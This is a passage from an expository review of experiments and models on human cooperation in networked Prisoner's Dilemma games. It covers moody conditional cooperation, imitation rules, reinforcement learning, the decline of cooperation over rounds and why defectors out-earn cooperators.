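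In the 2014 comparison, players' moves matched the last move of the highest earner in their neighbourhood 63% to 76% of the time, depending on the experiment. These matches are weak evidence of imitation, because there are only two moves and the highest earner was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be imitating. In Plön, the share of apparent imitation in each round was almost identical to the share of defection.

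The same randomisation test shows how much matching to expect by chance. In Madrid, matching was not significantly higher than in the rearranged data, and no participant reported in the questionnaire having copied their best-earning neighbour. In Plön, matching was slightly but significantly higher than in the rearranged data (p = 0.001 on the fixed grid and p = 0.028 in the shuffled control). A few people may therefore have imitated success some of the time, and Grujić and colleagues do not claim to have ruled this out.

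Even if players sometimes imitated others, the grid would not help cooperation, because random choices as frequent as those in the Plön experiment break up clusters of cooperators.

### Did players compare earnings?

Imitation could also be a matter of degree, with players more likely to copy a neighbour the more that neighbour out-earned them. Theorists often use the Fermi rule for this, named after a formula from physics. If a neighbour earned Δ more than the player, the player copies the neighbour with probability

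1/(1 + e^(−βΔ))

where β measures how strongly earnings influence the choice. When β is zero, the player copies with probability one half whatever the difference, and when β is very large, the player always copies a better earner and never a worse one. Traulsen and colleagues fitted this curve to the Plön data and got β = 1.20, with earnings in euros. A neighbour who earned 40 cents more would then be copied 62% of the time, and one who earned 40 cents less 38% of the time. Since nobody could see whom a player had in mind, they used the best-earning neighbour who had made the opposite move.

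The curve fitted the Plön data well, but the 2014 comparison found that it would fit Madrid and Zaragoza poorly. Grujić and colleagues also suspected that the good fit in Plön was a side effect of moody conditional cooperation. For example, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 6 points, while a defector with two earns 10. If they are neighbours, the cooperator is next to someone earning 4 more, and the defector is next to someone earning 4 less. On the Plön lines, the cooperator switches with a probability of 62.5% and the defector with a probability of 18%. A graph of switching against the neighbour's earnings minus the player's own would therefore slope upward, even if neither player had looked at the other's earnings.

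In the first of two tests, they divided the Plön data by the number of cooperating neighbours, from zero to four, and looked at the effect of earnings within each group. Among players with the same last move and the same number of cooperating neighbours, the difference in earnings no longer predicted who switched. Nearly all the data points were within the range produced by randomly rearranging the players.

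Second, they simulated both rules. Moody conditional cooperators, with settings fitted to each experiment, produced a Fermi-like curve, and most of the real data points fell within the simulations' range of variation. Players who followed the Fermi rule did not produce the moody pattern. Moody conditional cooperation can therefore explain both patterns in the data, whereas the Fermi rule can explain only one.

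Grujić and colleagues call this conclusion payoff irrelevance, but the term refers only to the neighbours' earnings. A player's own earnings may matter a great deal. The grid experiments can't separate their effect from that of the neighbours' choices, because under the broadcast rule a player's own move and the number of cooperating neighbours fully determine what the player earns. In Plön, a cooperator and a defector could never earn the same total, so someone who reacted only to their own earnings would look exactly like someone who counted cooperators.

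Other rules also fit some of the data. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) accounts for the Zaragoza results by assuming that players weigh their own interest against conforming to a norm. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) argues that the experiments rule out network reciprocity but don't show what mechanism replaces it. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* recommends finding out which rule people use through experiments that vary what players can see or record which information they ask for.

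### Steady players and the conditional majority

The fitted lines describe averages, and some people were nowhere near average. Grujić and colleagues sorted the Madrid participants into groups. They counted people as steady defectors or steady cooperators if they made the same choice more than two thirds of the time whatever their neighbours did, including those who never changed at all. Everyone else was a conditional cooperator:

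| | First fixed phase | Shuffled phase | Second fixed phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady cooperators | 3 (2%) | 3 (2%) | 9 (5%) |
| Conditional cooperators | 125 (74%) | 92 (54%) | 91 (54%) |
| Steady defectors | 41 (24%) | 74 (44%) | 69 (41%) |

The shares were quite different in Plön, where hardly anyone always defected and nobody cooperated in more than 65% of rounds. The 2014 comparison concludes that conditional cooperators are a majority and can make up almost the whole population, but it offers no explanation for the many pure defectors in Madrid. The shares also depend on the cutoff researchers use. For their simulations, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues defined steady players as those who made the same choice more than 80% of the time, rather than two thirds.

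Grujić and colleagues argue that the types are needed to explain the data. They simulated the Madrid experiment once with 169 identical moody players and once with the observed number of each type. Both simulations produced about the same average cooperation, but the one with types matched the real distributions of earnings and individual cooperation much better. With identical players, earnings were too similar and too few players cooperated or defected nearly all the time. Part of the better match is built in, since a simulation that starts with 33 players who always defect will end with at least 33 players who always defected. The match with the distribution of earnings is better evidence, because the researchers did not build it into the simulation.

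Chance alone can't explain the pure defectors, the 33 of 169 participants who defected in all 58 rounds of the second fixed phase. According to the lines fitted to the Madrid data, a conditional cooperator with two of eight neighbours cooperating has a 12.5% chance of returning to cooperation after each defection, so the chance of this person defecting in all 58 rounds is about one in 2,000.

This shows that people differed, but not that they came in three kinds. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, point out that steady players are extreme cases of the moody rule. Someone who never cooperates after defecting will defect forever after the first time, and someone who always cooperates after cooperating will never stop. Each person could then have their own pair of lines, with steady defectors at one end of a continuous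 range. Settling this would require fitting lines to each individual, but Cimini and Sánchez found the existing data too noisy. A person who played 47 rounds may have cooperated only ten times, far too few to estimate how their behaviour depended on the number of cooperating neighbours.

The Madrid table is also hard to reconcile with the idea that types are fixed traits. The same 169 people played all three phases, and the number of conditional cooperators fell by 34 between the first fixed phase and the second. Either many people changed type, or their choices in the first phase, when they were still learning the game, didn't reliably show their type.

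### Learning from one's own earnings

Moody conditional cooperation describes what people do but doesn't explain why. Cimini and Sánchez looked for an explanation by simulating 1,000 players, each with their own version of the moody rule, which they adjusted during the game using one of seven methods. Five were forms of imitation, which led either to universal defection or to results that depended on the network or the starting conditions. The sixth, in which players moved towards whatever would have earned more against their neighbours' last moves, always ended in universal defection.

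Only reinforcement learning matched the experiments. Players using it repeat actions that gave satisfactory results and avoid those that did not. Cooperation settled at about 30% on every network, and the players' rules ended up close to those fitted to the experiments. *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014), a companion paper, reports that networks generally make no difference under rules that ignore the neighbours' earnings.

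Ezaki, Horita and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, object that Cimini and Sánchez had built the moody rule into their players from the beginning. In that model, any outcome other than universal defection would look moody. Ezaki and colleagues therefore gave their own players no rule about neighbours and no information about them. Each player has only a probability of cooperating and an aspiration level, which is the average payoff per neighbour that they find satisfactory. After each round, the player compares the two:

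- If the payoff is above the aspiration level, the player becomes more likely to repeat the last move.
- If it is below, the player becomes less likely to repeat it.
- The bigger the gap, the bigger the change.

The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and players made the opposite of their intended move 20% of the time. Suppose a player who is equally inclined to cooperate and defect has an aspiration level of 0.5. With one of the sensitivity settings in the paper (β = 0.4), the model's formulas give the following chances of cooperating in the next round:

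| Cooperating neighbours out of four | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After cooperating | 44% | 61% | 73% |
| After defecting | 44% | 27% | 22% |

The pattern is moody, although the player never observes the neighbours. Someone who cooperates among cooperators earns 3 per neighbour, is satisfied and cooperates more, while someone who cooperates among defectors earns nothing and cooperates less. A defector always earns a satisfactory payoff, at least 1 from each neighbour, and defection becomes more satisfying as more neighbours cooperate. The two rows start at the same point and then separate, as the fitted lines do in Plön. In the full simulations, the line after defection is flatter than in this example because most players who just defected were already unlikely to cooperate.

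The pattern appears reliably only if the aspiration level is between S and P, so that the player is dissatisfied with being exploited but satisfied with mutual defection. Cimini and Sánchez had put the aspiration level between P and R and considered anything below P questionable, since it means being content with the outcome that everyone wants to escape. In the simulations by Ezaki and colleagues, however, players with an aspiration level between P and R cooperated more after defecting than after cooperating, the opposite of what people do. Ezaki and colleagues suggest that low aspirations protect people from steady defectors, because a player who is dissatisfied with mutual defection keeps switching back to cooperation and is exploited each time.

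### An experiment on learning

In *Reinforcement learning accounts for moody conditional cooperation behavior*, Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2017) tested these ideas on people in closed groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, participants could pay to give each of the other three twice the cost. Some kept the same partners throughout, and others got new partners every round.

With fixed partners, people were more likely to cooperate when more of the others had cooperated and when they had cooperated themselves in the previous round. But unlike in Madrid, the others' cooperation had about as strong an effect on people who had just defected as on those who had just cooperated. The rule in Madrid was moody because people who had just defected were no more likely, or even less likely, to cooperate when more of the others had. With changing partners, people did not respond to the others' cooperation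 at all, which matches the result in Madrid but not the one in Plön.

Horita and colleagues then fitted four models to the choices: plain conditional cooperation, a moody version and two kinds of reinforcement learning. The learning models fit about as well as the moody one when partners were fixed and better when partners changed. However, the fitted aspiration level was below the lowest possible payoff, so the model's players were satisfied with every outcome. In the 2016 simulations, an aspiration level that low mostly eliminated the moody pattern. The experiment therefore gives some support to reinforcement learning in general, but less to the particular version that explained the grid results. It also used closed groups instead of a grid, and the return on cooperation was lower than in Plön.

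### Does the rule change with the payoffs?

The neighbours' earnings seem to have had little influence, but the game's payoffs may still matter. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022), 138 people in the United States played eight two-player games with different payoffs, in which one player moved first and the other responded. Participants stated in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, and they learned no results until the end, so they could not adapt to a partner's behaviour.

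Only 26% of players gave the same responses in all eight games. Half of them always defected, and the other half always returned cooperation. Players returned cooperation less often when defecting would earn them more, and more often when defecting would do greater harm to their partner.

Both effects fit a theory by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which people dislike earning more than others. Let g be how much of each extra unit of earnings over the partner a person would give up to avoid the inequality. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth T − g(T − S) to them, and cooperating is worth R. They cooperate if

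g > (T − R)/(T − S)

This threshold ranged from 0.17 to 0.48 across the eight games, so a person with a fixed g of 0.3 would return cooperation in some games and defect in others.

Earlier evidence is mixed on whether changing a game's payoffs changes how people respond to cooperation. Gächter and colleagues cite an experiment by Clark and Sefton in which doubling the temptation payoff made people less likely to return cooperation. They also cite Thöni and Volk, who compared 17 public goods experiments and found similar shares of conditional cooperators despite different group sizes and returns. Both results could hold if the share of each type stays fairly stable while individuals switch types. People may also be more consistent when the game stays the same. In a study by Volk and colleagues, half of the participants chose the same strategy all three times they played a public goods game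 over five months.

Labels such as "steady defector" therefore describe how someone played a particular game, and may not apply to one with different payoffs. The moody rule has the same limitation. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues note that payoffs enter their model only through the fitted numbers, so it can't predict how people would play under different payoffs. Researchers would need to run a new experiment and fit the lines again.

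Reinforcement learning models can make such predictions because their players respond directly to what they earn. Ezaki and Masuda (2017), in *Reinforcement learning account of network reciprocity*, used almost the same model to simulate donation games with different benefits and numbers of neighbours. When each player had two neighbours, players cooperated more on a fixed ring than on a shuffled one if the benefit-to-cost ratio was 6, but about equally on both if it was 2.

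## Why cooperation falls and levels off

On all three grids, cooperation fell fastest at the start and much more slowly afterwards. In Zaragoza, the fall from about 40% to about 30% took most of the game.

Contributions in public goods games decline similarly. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation...*, cite a comparison of 237 such games in which contributions fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points per round. Cooperation in the Plön experiment fell at nearly the same rate, by about 55 points in 25 rounds.

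### From individual choices to the group's rate

Moody conditional cooperation is enough to produce a quick drop followed by a plateau. Let x be the share of players who cooperated in the last round. Among these players, a share p(x) cooperates again. Among the rest, a share q(x) returns to cooperation. The cooperation rate in the next round is then

x·p(x) + (1 − x)·q(x)

As an illustration, take p = 0.4 + 0.4x and q = 0.25 − 0.05x, which resemble the fitted lines but come from no experiment. If 60 out of 100 players cooperate, 64% of them (about 38) continue, and 22% of the 40 defectors (about 9) switch to cooperation. That makes 47 cooperators in the next round. Repeating the calculation gives this path:

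| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation rate | 60% | 47% | 40% | 36% | 34% | 33% |

Players follow the same rule throughout. Cooperation falls at first because about 22 cooperators switch to defecting while only 9 defectors switch to cooperating, and the fall then makes the remaining cooperators less likely to continue. It levels off at one third, where players keep switching but 16 switch in each direction every round.

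The rate stays above zero because some defectors always return to cooperating. If everyone in this example defected, 25 out of 100 would cooperate in the next round, and the rate would climb back towards one third. If defectors never returned, as under GRIM, cooperation would die out unless cooperators always kept cooperating.

With the Madrid lines for conditional cooperators (p = 0.38 + 0.62x and q = 0.15 − 0.10x), cooperation settles at 21%. Full cooperation would also last, because p = 1 when x = 1, but if 10% of the players defected, cooperation would fall below 30% within seven rounds.

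Economists explain the decline in public goods games in much the same way. In their view, most people are willing to give if others do, but they tend to give slightly less than they expect others to give, so giving unravels even in a group with no committed free riders (described in Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020, *The stability of conditional cooperation*).

### Why the network drops out of the formula

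The formula doesn't include the number of neighbours or the shape of the network. But players react to their own neighbours, not to the whole population, so using x for both groups requires two assumptions.

The number of neighbours need not affect average cooperation, partly because a player's chance of cooperating changes linearly with the share of neighbours who cooperate. A player with two neighbours can only see none, half or all of them cooperate, while a player with eight can see nine different shares. The average share is the same for both, and when the response is linear, the average chance of cooperating depends only on that average share. The number of neighbours would matter if people cooperated only when all their neighbours had. With 60% of players cooperating at random, all of a player's neighbours cooperate 36% of the time if there are two of them and less than 2% of the time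 if there are eight.

The other assumption is that cooperators and defectors have similar neighbours, so assortment is close to zero. If cooperators had more cooperating neighbours than defectors did, more of them would keep cooperating. With the illustrative lines, though, the effect is small. An assortment of 0.1 on a grid would raise the final cooperation rate from 33% to 35%, and even 0.33, the value behind the b/c > k rule for four neighbours, would raise it only to about 40%. On a network with hubs, the formula also assumes that hubs cooperate about as often as everyone else, which matters because they are neighbours to many people.

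The formula takes p and q as given. If players learn from their earnings, p and q can come to depend on the network. In Ezaki and Masuda's simulations, for example, a fixed ring increased cooperation when the benefit-to-cost ratio was high.

### The simulation that predicted network invariance

Before the results from Zaragoza appeared, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues simulated the Madrid rule on other networks. Their 10,000 players were a mixture of the three types found in Madrid. Steady cooperators cooperated 80% of the time, steady defectors cooperated 20% of the time, and conditional cooperators followed the moody rule. The researchers tried many mixtures, and for each one, average cooperation over 200 runs did not depend on the network.

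With steady players included, the formula applies only to the conditional cooperators. If P is the share of them who cooperate and c is the cooperation rate of the whole population, P in the next round is p(c)·P + q(c)·(1 − P). The steady players add a constant amount of cooperation. In this calculation, the final cooperation rate of the population depends only on how many players of each type there are.

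One set of runs started with 59% cooperation, close to the rate in Madrid. About 5% of the players were steady cooperators, 59% were steady defectors who still cooperated a third of the time, and the rest were conditional cooperators who all cooperated in the first round. The formula predicts that cooperation falls to 49%, 42% and 38% in the next three rounds and levels off at about 34%. The network and the number of players slightly changed the path of cooperation, but with 10,000 players all the curves were close to the formula's predictions. The network strongly affected only the distribution of earnings, because a player's earnings depend on which types are nearby.

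The simulation could not show that real people ignore networks, because its players followed a rule that left out everything about the network except the share of cooperating neighbours. But its prediction contradicted the models with hubs, and the Zaragoza experiment supported it, with cooperation on the two networks within four points of each other. The simulation was less accurate about timing, since its decline ended after a few rounds while the real one continued for most of the game.

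### What a fixed rule leaves unexplained

The lines fitted to the Zaragoza data have the same problem. The supplement by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues gives p = 0.457 + 0.122x and q = 0.350 − 0.149x for the grid. With these lines, cooperation that starts at 60% falls to 42% after one round and 38% after two, then settles at 37%. This matches the quick drop but not the later decline to about 30%. Because the lines are fitted to all 51 rounds, they describe average behaviour and miss any change during the game.

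The table shows how much the chance of returning to cooperation after a defection would need to fall if the line after cooperation stayed the same.

| | Plön | Zaragoza grid | Zaragoza heterogeneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rate according to the fitted lines | 22% | 37% | 39% |
| Actual rate at the end | about 15% | about 30% | about 30% |
| Chance of returning, from the fitted lines | 21% | 31% | 30% |
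| Chance of returning that would produce the actual rate | 13% | 22% | 21% |

A drop of eight or nine points in the chance of returning would therefore account for the slow part of the decline in all three cases. Two experiments provide some direct evidence of such a drop. When Grujić and colleagues compared early and late rounds in Madrid's first fixed phase, the chance of returning was the only part of the rule that changed. In Plön, Grujić and colleagues found that players who had made the same move as all their neighbours became less likely to switch as the game went on. Nearly all of these players were defectors surrounded by defectors.

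Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues offer a more drastic explanation for the Zaragoza results, that some conditional cooperators give up and become lasting defectors. They divided the fixed phase into blocks of ten rounds and found that the number of people who never or rarely cooperated grew from block to block, whatever cutoff they used for "rarely". They also found more such people in the shuffled phase, where retaliation is pointless.

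These counts do not show that anyone gave up for good. Someone with a 20% chance of cooperating again after each defection has an 11% chance of defecting ten more times in a row. If the chance of cooperating again falls to 15%, the chance of ten more defections rises to 20%. A small drop in many people's willingness to cooperate would therefore also produce more people who never cooperate in a block. Researchers would have to follow individuals for longer to tell the two explanations apart. In Madrid, Grujić and colleagues found no sign of a GRIM-like strategy, which suggests that giving up for good was not the main cause there.

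### A direct test of whether conditional cooperators change

Andreozzi and colleagues asked people in every round how they would respond to each amount a partner might send, so that they could detect a change in someone's rule for responding even if other people's behaviour changed too. Their 134 participants at the University of Trento played ten rounds of a two-player game, with a randomly drawn partner in each round. Each player had 100 tokens and could send the other 0, 50 or 100 of them, and the experimenters tripled whatever a player sent. Participants gave their responses before learning whether they would move first or second.

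About two thirds of participants began as conditional cooperators of some kind. Of the 54 who initially matched the first player's transfer exactly, only 16 still mostly did so in the last five rounds. Of the 35 who initially sent nothing regardless of what the first player did, 27 still mostly did so. Many conditional cooperators became unconditional defectors, but the opposite change almost never happened.

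Participants were answering the same hypothetical question each time, so pessimism about their partners cannot fully explain why their answers changed. Some participants saw how their partner would have responded to every transfer, and this made no detectable difference. The change in answers supports the idea that conditional cooperators become defectors, but the game was quite different from the one on the grids. Partners were anonymous and changed at random, so participants had little reason to build cooperation with anyone.

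### Did people learn that defection pays?

Another possibility is that many participants did not understand the game at first, cooperated by mistake, and then learned from their earnings that defecting pays more. The grid experiments can't test this, because participants saw their own earnings and their neighbours' choices.

Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two kinds of information. They had 616 participants in Lausanne play a public goods game for nine rounds in groups of four. After each round, some groups saw only their own earnings, some saw only what the others had contributed, some saw both and some saw neither:

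| Information after each round | Decline per round |
|---|---|
| Neither | about 1.0 points |
| Others' contributions only | 1.9 points |
| Own earnings only | 3.6 points |
| Both | about 3.4 points |

Contributions fell faster when people saw their earnings (p = 0.007). Anyone who understood the game and knew what the others had contributed could have worked out their own earnings, so seeing them should have made no difference.

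Before the main game, participants played one round with computers that chose at random. Contributing could not help anyone in that round, but 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of what they had. When they played with the computers again after the game, they contributed less, and the drop was largest among those who had seen their earnings. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* also reports that people grouped with random computer players learned from their earnings to contribute less, even in groups of twelve.

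This is strong evidence that confusion contributes to early cooperation. Burton-Chellew and Guérin's further conclusion, that conditional cooperation hardly matters to the decline, is harder to accept. The decline did not differ significantly between groups that saw others' contributions and groups that saw nothing, but the estimate was so imprecise that seeing others' contributions could have sped up the decline by as much as 2.2 points per round. Contributions also fell by 18 points over the game among people who never saw their earnings. In Suri and Watts's experiment, people did respond when a computer-controlled neighbour gave everything or nothing.

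*Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* combines the two kinds of explanation in one model. Players learn from what they earned and from what the other move would have earned, which pushes them towards defection. They also feel bound by a norm, which influences them more when their neighbours comply with it, and especially when they have just complied themselves. The model reproduces the decline in cooperation on the Zaragoza grid from 60% to about 35%, and the spread of individual cooperation rates. But the researchers fitted it to those same data and assumed the network has no effect, so it shows only that such a mixture is possible.

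### Did people expect the game to end?

The grid experiments do not fit the explanation that selfish players may cooperate for a while to keep others cooperating, then defect once the end is near. Cooperation fell most in the first rounds and changed little in the last ones. The Plön participants also did not know how many rounds they would play, and the Zaragoza instructions gave only a rough range of 50 to 70.

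An experiment in which players knew when each game would end shows the pattern when this motive is at work. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people each play up to 400 two-player games over twenty weekdays. Each game lasted ten rounds, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1, and players were randomly assigned a new partner for each game. Cooperation was high in the early rounds of a game and dropped sharply in the last few.

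At first the drop came earlier from day to day, as backward induction suggests. One player described being cheated repeatedly in the final rounds, then defecting at first in the tenth round, later in the ninth and finally in the eighth. But the unravelling stopped after about a week. Mao and colleagues found no significant change from one day to the next after that, and cooperation over the whole experiment stayed above 84%.

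They attribute this to 36 players, almost 40% of the total, whom they call resilient cooperators. These players usually cooperated until their partner defected, although this cost them money. The other 58 gradually began defecting earlier, but defecting very early did not pay, because a resilient partner would have kept cooperating.

In a simulation without resilient cooperators, cooperation unravelled all the way to the first round. When 40% of the simulated players were resilient, cooperation remained stable for at least 4,000 games. Stopping the unravelling required about 10% of players to be resilient.

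Conditional cooperation can therefore last when people play in pairs, but the same strategy would fail on a grid. A resilient cooperator stops when a partner defects, and someone with many neighbours nearly always has one who defects. If each neighbour independently has a 60% chance of cooperating, all four cooperate 13% of the time. A single session can also be misleading, since many players in the experiment who seemed to be conditional cooperators on the first day had changed a week later. The grid experiments lasted an hour or two, so they could have the same problem.

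### What happens after a restart

In the Madrid experiment, cooperation started above 50% in the first fixed phase, declined, and then jumped to 32% at the start of the second, which had the same rules. Cooperation did not return to its original level, as would be expected if people had learned to defect. But learning alone should have left it where the first phase ended, so the jump suggests that people were still willing to cooperate and had stopped because their neighbours had.

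Cooperation did not jump at the start of the shuffled phases in Madrid and Zaragoza. Mao and colleagues did see a jump at the start of each game, when players got new partners but then kept them for ten rounds. People seem to try cooperating again when they expect to keep the same partners for a while.

Time away from the game may also raise cooperation. In Mao's experiment, cooperation in the ninth round was 17 points higher in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before, and in the tenth round it was 14 points higher, even though the rules were the same and the players had not forgotten them. The simulation did not reproduce this jump, because its players only updated their beliefs about others.

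A study outside the laboratory found restarts that worked for years. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone over five years. Each group, usually of five members, was jointly responsible for a loan, and if the group failed to repay it in full, every member lost access to further credit. Each member was therefore tempted to pay less and let the others make up the difference.

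Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of the monthly payment that arrived on time fell by an average of 0.64 points per month. It rose by 4.24 points when a new loan began, although the members were mostly the same. The decline was faster with each new loan.

Sabin and colleagues argue that learning cannot explain this pattern, since experienced borrowers would have nothing left to learn about the rules or one another. Expecting a final loan does not explain it either, because the lender set no limit on the number of loans. In 73 interviews, borrowers and staff described people who became relaxed or got tired of paying. The researchers conclude that motivation wears off and that a fresh start temporarily restores it.

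Part of the rebound may come from the lender's staff, who reminded borrowers of their shared responsibility before each new loan. The borrowers' situation also differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a member gains by paying when that payment decides whether credit is kept or lost. Loss of motivation could still help explain the slow decline in Zaragoza, where pupils made more than a hundred similar choices in about an hour, but nobody has tested this on a grid.

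## Why defectors earn more than cooperators

On all three grids, the players who cooperated more often earned less. In their 2014 comparison, Grujić and colleagues plotted each player's total earnings against the share of rounds in which the player cooperated. They divided earnings by the average for the whole experiment so that games with different payoffs could be compared. A straight line fitted to the points had a slope of −0.61 in Plön, −0.64 in Madrid and −0.50 in Zaragoza (p < 0.001 in each case).

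A slope of −0.61 means that someone who cooperated in 50% of the rounds earned less than someone who cooperated in 40%, by about 6% of the average payoff. The fitted line passes through the average player, so if players cooperate 30% of the time on average, it runs from 1.18 times the average payoff for someone who never cooperates to 0.57 times for someone who always does. Grujić and colleagues likewise report that full defectors could earn twice as much as full cooperators. This comparison extrapolates from the data, since hardly anyone always cooperated.

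### What the payoffs alone predict

Defecting never earns a player less than cooperating would in the same round. Defectors could still earn less than cooperators overall if cooperators had more cooperative neighbours. Suppose first that they do not. If 30% of players cooperate, then everyone with four neighbours has on average 1.2 who cooperate:

| Points per round | Plön payoffs (4, 3, 1, 0) | Zaragoza payoffs (10, 7, 0, 0) |
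|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1.2 × 3 = 3.6 | 1.2 × 7 = 8.4 |
| Defector | 1.2 × 4 + 2.8 × 1 = 7.6 | 1.2 × 10 = 12 |
| Average player | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| Gap divided by the average | 0.63 | 0.33 |

The last row gives the size of the expected slope, which is negative. In Plön the observed slope was almost equal to the expected one. Madrid used the same payoffs as Zaragoza, and having eight neighbours doubles every amount without changing the ratios, so the expected slope in both Spanish experiments was about −0.33. The observed slopes there were clearly steeper.

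With the Spanish payoffs, a defector earns 10/7 as much as a cooperator whatever the cooperation rate, because all income comes from cooperating neighbours. In Plön the ratio falls as cooperation rises, from about 2 when 30% cooperate to about 1.5 when 60% do.

### How much assortment cooperators need

Now let cooperators have more cooperative neighbours than defectors do. Take the donation game, in which cooperating costs c per neighbour and gives each neighbour b. Let u be the share of cooperators among a cooperator's k neighbours, and v the share among a defector's. Their earnings are then:

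- Cooperator: k(ub − c)
- Defector: kvb

The cooperator earns more if ub − c > vb, which rearranges to

u − v > c/b

The left-hand side is the assortment. The number of neighbours and the overall cooperation rate cancel out. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with assortment in place of relatedness.

The Plön payoffs are a donation game with c/b = 1/3, plus one point per neighbour for everybody. With 30% of players cooperating on a grid, the earnings change with assortment as follows:

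| Assortment | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours | 30% | 44% | 53% | 65% |
| Cooperators among a defector's neighbours | 30% | 24% | 20% | 15% |
| Cooperator earns | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| Defector earns | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

The average player earns 6.4 in every column. Assortment only changes who gets the points.

In the models, cooperation does not always spread when cooperators earn more on average. The calculation behind the b/c > k rule implies an assortment of about 0.33 with four neighbours, so cooperators and defectors would earn the same with the Plön payoffs. The rule still predicts that defectors win in this case, because it compares only a cooperator and a defector next to the same empty place.

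The Spanish payoffs have no single c/b ratio, so cooperators earn more than defectors when 7u > 10v, where u and v are the shares of cooperators among the neighbors of cooperators and defectors, respectively. On a grid, this requires an assortment (u − v) of 0.11 at 30% cooperation and about 0.20 at 60%. Slight clustering of cooperators would have closed the earnings gap in Zaragoza once cooperation had settled near 30%.

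The assortment a network produces depends partly on its shape. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, a simulation study, argues that assortment falls as the average number of neighbours rises. In the ring experiments by Rand and colleagues, clusters formed when b/c was greater than k, and defectors no longer earned significantly more than cooperators.

### What the slopes add as evidence

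Players who chose by tossing biased coins would also produce a negative slope, so the slope alone is little evidence of how people make decisions. It is evidence of who their neighbours were, because if lasting clusters had protected cooperators, the slope would have been flatter than the payoffs alone predict, or even positive.

Simulations confirm that the correlation is not automatic. Jung and Hoey simulated players who copied either their highest-earning neighbour or a random one. Copying makes neighbours alike, and a significant negative correlation appeared in only 30 of 99 combinations of rule, payoffs and network. It depended heavily on the payoffs, as the c/b condition suggests, appearing in 27 of 33 combinations with c/b = 0.5 and in none with c/b = 0.1.

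The Plön experiment, by contrast, showed no sign of such protection. The slope was close to what random neighbours would produce, and in their 2012 reanalysis Grujić and colleagues found no significant difference between the slopes on the fixed grid and in the shuffled control. The standard deviation of earnings was also the same in both, at €2.30.

The steeper Spanish slopes suggest that frequent cooperators had slightly less cooperative neighbours than defectors did. The slopes would be about as steep as the observed ones if people who always cooperated had neighbours who cooperated five to ten percentage points less often than the neighbours of people who always defected.

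Moody conditional cooperation could produce such a difference, because defectors with generous neighbours were the least likely to return to cooperation. Part of the correlation would then reflect the effect of good earnings on defection, and the slope would overstate how much cooperating reduced earnings. The Madrid experiment offers weak support. In its first fixed phase, steady defectors had on average 1.66 neighbours of their own type, compared with 1.92 expected by chance, but this difference is only about one standard deviation.

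### A different reading of the Madrid data

In their original paper on the Madrid experiment, Grujić and colleagues thought that defectors had hardly any advantage. They reported similar earnings for steady cooperators, steady defectors and conditional cooperators, especially in the second fixed phase. They attributed the defectors' slight lead in the first phase to the longer period of high cooperation at its start. The slope of −0.64 comes from that first phase, so the two analyses use partly different data.

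Comparing types is also an insensitive way to detect the earnings gap, because conditional cooperators defected most of the time too. With the Madrid payoffs and random neighbours, someone who cooperates 30% of the time earns less than someone who cooperates 10% of the time, but the difference is only about 7% of average earnings, which is easy to miss in a histogram.

The nine steady cooperators of the second phase were somewhat clustered, so they may also have earned more than they would have if placed at random. If steady cooperators cooperated 90% of the time and everyone else 20%, a steady cooperator would earn about 18 cents in a round in which they cooperated, compared with 13 cents without the clustering and 19 cents for a defector. Nine people are too few to be sure, but clustering on this small scale could have hidden most of the gap in earnings between cooperators and defectors.

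Grujić and colleagues concluded that players had, on average, no real incentive to change type. Even equal average earnings would not support that conclusion, because the temptation to defect in a given round would remain.

### Individual and group earnings

The negative correlation compares players within a group, and it does not mean that cooperation is wasteful. With the Zaragoza payoffs, four neighbours and no assortment, earnings per round depend on the group's cooperation rate as follows:

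| Cooperation rate | 30% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 8.4 | 16.8 | 28 |
| Defector | 12 | 24 | 40 (a lone defector) |
| Average player | 10.9 | 19.7 | 28 |

Defectors earn more than cooperators in every column, but a cooperator in the 60% group earns more than a defector in the 30% group. A player who switches to cooperation gives up 3 points for each cooperating neighbour, while each neighbour gains 7 or 10. Each switch therefore adds between 16 and 40 points to the total. The instructions by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues told the Zaragoza pupils that they and a neighbour would earn more overall if both chose the cooperative colour.

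Pooling groups with different cooperation rates can reverse the correlation between cooperation and earnings. In two equally large groups with the Plön payoffs, one with 10% cooperation and the other with 90%, defectors would earn 4 points more than cooperators within each group. Across both groups, however, cooperators would average 9.8 points and defectors 6.2, because most cooperators are in the group with 90% cooperation, where everyone earns more.

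The Plön slope combines fifteen groups and measures earnings against the average for the whole experiment. If some groups stayed more cooperative than others, their members both cooperated more and earned more, which would make the slope flatter than it was within a typical group. Madrid and Zaragoza had only one group on each grid, so their slopes do not have this problem.

### Do players respond to the gap?

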